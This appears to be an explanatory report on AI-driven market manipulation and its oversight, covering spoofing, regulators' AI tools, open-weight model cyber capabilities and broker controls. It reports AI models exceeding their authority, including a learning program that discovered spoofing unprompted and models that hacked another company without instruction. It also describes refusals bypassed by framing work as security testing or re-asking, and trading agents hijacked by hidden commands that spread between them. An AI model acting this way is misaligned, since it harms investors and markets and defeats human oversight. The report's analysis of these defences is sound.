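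Regulators knew within hours that Knight and Citigroup were responsible for their mistaken trades, but took more than a year to fine them. Part of that time went to ordinary legal work, and the delay mattered little because the firms had stopped the mistaken trades long before. Delay matters more with spoofing, since Sarao and traders at JPMorgan kept spoofing for years.

Investigators can be much quicker when the evidence leads to one person, as it did to Mark Jakob after the Emulex hoax. Regulators can also freeze profits before they know whose they are. In February 2013, a day after the food company Heinz announced its sale, the SEC obtained a court order freezing a Swiss account that had made about $1.7 million by betting that Heinz's shares would rise. It didn't yet know who had placed the trades. The SEC suspected insider dealing, but the same power would work against someone who bet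 on a crash and then caused it.

### When nobody meant to manipulate the price

Spoofing is illegal in America only if the trader intended to cancel the orders. Since traders cancel well over nine in ten orders on American share exchanges for ordinary reasons, prosecutors need evidence of that intent. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted of spoofing, used a program written by a human programmer, who testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

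No one told Byrd's learning program to spoof. It discovered spoofing because it was profitable. A prosecutor could examine its code and every message its owner sent and find no evidence that anyone wanted a false price. Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asks what could replace *scienter*, the legal term for guilty intent, if no person is behind a financial crime (Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*). He was responding to the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company without human instruction.

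Regulators can already act without proving intent. The SEC only had to prove that Knight lacked proper controls, and a firm whose program learned to spoof could face the same kind of charge. European civil law goes further and treats an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a misleading signal about supply or demand, whatever the trader's purpose. That would cover a learning program, but it also increases the risk for honest traders, because any large order they cancel might have misled others. A reasonable compromise would be to treat the first incident as a failure of supervision, and to treat the firm as knowing what its program does once someone has warned the firm.

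These solutions depend on finding a firm to hold responsible. A saboteur who tells an AI agent to crash a market clearly intends the crash, but investigators may never find the instructions, which could be on a computer in another country. The offence is then harder to prove than when a trader discusses the plan in a bank's own chat system.

### Many accounts and many countries

Limits on each customer provide very little protection when many customers sell at once. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 sales of $30,000 each together crashed the price, though no broker would have blocked any one of them.

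A broker could limit how much of one company's stock its customers' AI agents may sell in total within a few minutes, without having to judge who was honest. But if the company really had collapsed, the limit would trap some small investors while professional investors got out, so it would have to delay sales briefly, not ban them. It also can't work across brokers, because each sees only its own customers.

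An exchange sees all brokers' orders on its own market, and few authorities see much beyond that. Haque (2026), in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance*, reports a suggestion that AI could help track abuse across products and trading venues. AI could help a firm that already has the data, but combining records from several companies and countries still requires permission. In the Jane Street case, SEBI had an easier job than most regulators would, because the shares, futures and options all traded in India, under its authority.

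The gaps between markets are growing. In an October speech to the City of London, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, mentioned round-the-clock trading, weekend pricing and markets that develop alongside conventional exchanges. He said a threat could begin outside the FCA's authority and still harm the markets it oversees, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026).

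Most countries' market regulators have agreed to share evidence. That helps against criminals, who can also be extradited, as Sarao was from Britain to the United States. It won't help against a government, which is unlikely to hand over its own agents and can treat a fine as a cost of the operation or refuse to pay it.

### Regulators' own AI

Supervisors are starting to use AI themselves. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported on 4 December that agencies were using it to monitor firms' exposures and communications. The FCA receives a billion rows of market data a day and has been exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring (Rathi, 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). It has since said it plans to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes sooner, according to Law360's *FCA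 Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

The main difficulty is investigating suspicious patterns rather than finding them, because detection software produces far more alerts than people can check. Byrd's spoofing recognizer raised 36 false alarms in about half a million sequences of 20 orders and cancellations. If all of the FCA's billion daily rows were orders or cancellations, they would make 50 million such sequences, and the same error rate would produce about 3,600 false alarms a day. Real markets are messier than Byrd's simulation, so the true number would probably be higher.

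AI agents could sort through those alarms, gather each trader's history and pass the most serious alarms to staff. Rathi proposed roughly this in October, when he said that agents could review cases and point out gaps in the evidence. His draft speech left judgments about possible AI-driven manipulation to human specialists and gave no timetable. Leaving those judgments to specialists is sensible, but they will still need more than a few minutes to decide whether to freeze an account.

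European authorities are less far along. Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens* reports that the executive directors of ESMA and the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority described both ambitions and obstacles at a conference in Paris. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde said in a speech that AI is testing regulators' ability to see risks that build up across many institutions.

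### Would more rules help?

In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chair Paul Atkins 13 questions about "herding behavior" and "correlated trading decisions" by AI agents at registered brokers, according to Wang and Saxena. A year earlier, the SEC had withdrawn a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, is more worried about hacking. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 ministers in August that advanced AI could change the speed and scale of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence in markets. The board wants coordinated protocols for releasing the most advanced models and better plans for recovering when several institutions fail together. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic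 risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) also reports a warning from FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, mainly about the quality of AI-written messages to clients.

Rathi doubts that new rules are the answer. He said that threats to market integrity were "as serious as I have seen them", but that rulemaking responds too slowly and regulators who rely on it would be "chasing yesterday's market" (Lyon, 2026, *Threats to financial system 'on steroids' after AI boom, FCA chief warns*). The following month the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, as well as for technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in finance.

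The Knight and Citigroup cases support part of his argument, because the rules were already in force and the firms' controls didn't work. Testing those controls would have done more good than another rule. But detailed rules work well for hard limits. A maximum order size, for example, is easy to write down and check, and it doesn't go out of date when the trader is an AI agent. The obvious gap is the lack of a limit on the combined sales of many agents, and regulators can't test whether firms comply with such a limit until a rule sets one.

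### Prevention and punishment

Hard limits at a broker block oversized orders before they reach the market, and identity checks prevent the crudest attempts. Almost all other safeguards come into play only after the price has moved, including exchange inquiries, reports of suspicious customers and searches of the audit trail.

Punishment can still deter people who want to keep their money or their jobs, but a state that wants disorder has neither concern. A criminal who needs to close a bet and withdraw the profit risks having the money frozen in the first few days, long before any trial. A trader at a bank could lose a career.

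Records are still useful against such an attacker because they can help officials work out what caused a sudden crash when they have to decide whether to cancel trades, reassure the public or accuse another government. American regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of the 2010 crash. If regulators could establish within a day that an honest fund's badly designed program had caused a crash, they could say so before rumours of an attack did more damage than the selling.

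## Would limits on access to AI models help?

Brokers and regulators judge the orders they receive, whether a person or an AI decided on the trade. AI companies and governments could act earlier by limiting who can use a capable model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. It can also choose whether to publish the model's *weights*, the files of learned numbers needed to run a copy. A broker can decide whether an AI agent may place orders, and on what terms.

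### What developers forbid and what they can see

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the rules for using its Claude models, rules out most market manipulation without naming it, by banning illegal activity, fraud, misleading information and break-ins to financial systems. Its ban on planting misleading content in the sources AI systems draw on closely fits attacks on AI trading agents. That ban covers networks of websites that pretend to confirm one another's claims, which could defeat the second-source check that worked so well in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

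To protect customers, the policy also requires a qualified person to review any personal recommendation to buy or sell a particular investment. The rule exempts an AI that carries out a decision someone has already made, but it isn't clear how it applies when a customer lets an agent choose the trades. Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with some government customers, so the public rules don't necessarily apply to a state.

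A model can refuse a request only if something in it looks wrong. An instruction to sell 1,500 shares looks the same whether it comes from a saboteur or an ordinary investor. Honest trading firms place and cancel orders all day, so a request for code that does this is weak evidence of manipulation. In Byrd's experiment with social media posts, no single request to the language model revealed the purpose.

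Refusals should work better against hacking, because breaking into a clearing house is harmful whatever the reason, but people still get around them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. The hackers got past its refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing, and they broke into a few of their targets. Anthropic spotted the activity, then spent about ten days tracing it, banning accounts and notifying victims. Monitoring caught the attack after refusals had failed to stop it, because the company could look at many requests together.

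Anthropic has published reports on misuse since March 2025, and it cited the first of them in its *Usage Policy Update* (2025) when it tightened its rules on hacking. These reports are useful evidence of what criminals and states try, but they cover only the misuse that was detected.

A ban also helps only if it keeps the person out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in its November report on AI-assisted attacks that some attackers were using illicitly resold access to models, which means the developer sees only the reseller's account. Anthropic forbids reselling, but the rule is hard to enforce at scale. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Anthropic has accused Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If thousands of false customers can get through, a company could easily miss one careful attacker.

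### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to only a limited group of companies. The group included large software makers and JPMorgan Chase, and its job was to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Security professionals can now also apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

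How well this approach, called *staged release*, works depends on how long other AI developers take to catch up. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a comparable jump in the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Staged release also helps the companies on the list first. JPMorgan can afford a team to act on hundreds of newly discovered flaws, while a small broker may hear of a flaw only when its software supplier issues a fix.

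### How far behind are open-weight models?

The head start ends when someone publishes an *open-weight model* of similar ability, which anyone can download and run without the developer's control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people with the weights can often undo it easily. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but asking again a few times was enough to get past the refusal.

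Researchers measure the lag by finding when a closed model first did as well as the open model does now. AISI compared models on hacking tasks, as did Lee and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Epoch AI also tracks general ability on its page *Open-weight models*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general score that combines many tests.

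| What was measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, most of 2025 (AISI) | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Lee and Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Average since January | 4 months |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 3 months |
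| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 6 months |

The hacking figures are consistent with the lag of four to eight months that Breeden gave in June. General benchmark scores may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. All these figures are measured from the day a closed model became available, and companies may have had equally good models privately for some time before that.

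An attacker needs only a model good enough for the target, not the best one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British and American governments ran in July on Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. One test used a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a full break-in takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of a human expert's time. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no staff defending it, and its designers had deliberately left a way in, so it was probably more like the network of a neglected supplier than that of a stock exchange.

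The next version was much stronger. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model matched Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's June models, on three new simulated networks with better security. Neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot had published the weights on 4 November, so about seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected companies, anyone could download a model comparable, on these tests, to a later Mythos model. That is enough time to install many software fixes, but too little to replace an old settlement system.

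### Taking hacking out of the training data

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
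| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing hacking material from the training data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor. An attacker who found it inadequate could download DeepSeek's model instead. Removing the material should last longer than training a model to refuse, because a user would have to teach the model the missing skills. But much of what a good hacker needs is ordinary software skill, which a company selling a coding model would not want to remove.

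Restrictions on closed models may also slow open ones indirectly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of *distilling* Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links this accusation to K3's poor hacking scores. If Fable wouldn't answer questions about hacking, K3 could not have learned much about hacking from it. If that explains the scores, the effect was gone within about three months.

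Some attacks don't need an advanced model. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Restricting the best models wouldn't have prevented this, but sending out the fixes sooner would have.

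### The connection to a brokerage account

A downloaded model can still trade only if someone accepts its orders, so brokers have some control regardless of who made the model or whether its safeguards work.

Ordinary identity checks tell a broker who the customer is, but not who controls the customer's AI agent. An attacker can hijack an honest customer's agent, and the hijacking could spread to other agents. Wang and Saxena point out that if ten agents read the same channel, one hijacked agent could start an outbreak even when the others use the model that best resists hidden commands. Those commands worked on that model 11% of the time in the tests described earlier, so ten readers would mean an average of 1.1 newly hijacked agents, each of which could pass the command on. With nine readers, the average is 0.99, and the spread should die out.

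Brokers could give each agent its own login, with its own limits, and cancel it without closing the customer's account. Robinhood's separate accounts for agents are a step in this direction. The limits need to cover more than the cash in the account, because options let a small sum control many more shares than it could buy. This is one reason Wang and Saxena consider agents that trade options more dangerous. A broker could also record which model each agent uses and pause every agent using a model if someone found a serious flaw in it. But when customers connect their own agents, the broker has to rely on them to report the model accurately.

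Asking the customer to approve every trade is the simplest check, but Breeden thinks it is unlikely to be realistic for everything agents do. She also asks how a user of an AI payment agent proves consent, and who pays when the agent gets it wrong. These questions also need answers for trading agents. If a hijacked agent sells a customer's shares at the bottom of a crash, the broker can truthfully say that the order came from the right account.

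Some cryptocurrency exchanges consist only of software, with no broker and no customer accounts. An AI agent can trade there without anyone checking who owns the agent.

### Which attacks each control would reach

| Attack | Developers' rules and monitoring | Limits on publishing weights | Controls on agents' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling billions of dollars of futures | None, since an ordinary program can do it | None | Some, through order limits |
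| False news | Slight | Slight | Only if the attacker also bets on the price |
| Spoofing | Slight | None | Some, because the broker sees the cancelled orders |
| Deceiving other people's AI agents | Slight | Slight | Strong |
| Hacking an exchange, bank or pipeline | Strong for a few months | A delay of some months | None |

Limits on access to AI models have little effect on false news. Forgery is the easy part, as the earlier hoaxes showed, and any open model from the past two years can write a fluent press release. Developers can do more against a campaign of dozens of matching fakes, because it would leave a pattern in their records, but only if the attacker uses their service.

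Access rules do least against firms and states that train their own trading programs. Reinforcement learning of the kind Byrd used doesn't require a language model or much computing power. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The longest simulations by Dou and colleagues ran for 50 billion rounds. Even at 1,000 calculations a round, that is 5 × 10¹³ calculations, or one 200-billionth of the threshold. Officials applying this rule would never notice a program that had learned to manipulate prices, so market regulators would have to detect it from its orders.

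### Laws and proposals

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. The code of practice that helps companies comply lists four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and "harmful manipulation", which means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Harmful manipulation could include a mass campaign of false financial news. The act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which covers deciding who gets a loan but does not cover trading.

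California's 2025 law on the most advanced models covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Losses from a market crash could easily exceed that sum. But the law applies only if the model does one of a few specified things, such as carrying out a cyberattack or a theft without meaningful human oversight. It would probably cover a model that broke into a clearing house by itself, but not a person who used a model to write a hoax. Companies must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, to the state's emergency services office rather than a financial regulator.

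The federal government has relied on a voluntary scheme to review advanced models for cyber risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the scheme covers certain closed models but reportedly no open ones so far, which leaves out the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for stricter legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testers, and the government could block training that looked too dangerous. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. For markets, the main benefit would be more time to fix software before attackers had better tools. The plan doesn't address trading, and an American law could not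 make a Chinese company wait.

### What restrictions would cost

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford assessments and testers that a new competitor might not be able to. But it applies more to badly designed rules than to rules in general. California, for instance, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

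Restrictions also hurt defenders. A bank that can't send its customers' records to an outside company can run an open model on its own computers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release in the same article, called this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both points apply to finance, where a large bank is better able than a small broker to use open models and adapt its defenses quickly.

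In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view after a run of serious software flaws came to light in October. He thought the strain on security teams might mean the system was working, since people were rushing to fix the flaws. That is plausible for the software those teams get to.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that American politicians considered banning open weights this summer and decided against it. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but the decision looks right as far as market attacks are concerned. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. A ban that applied only in the United States would have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but attackers could still have downloaded Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.
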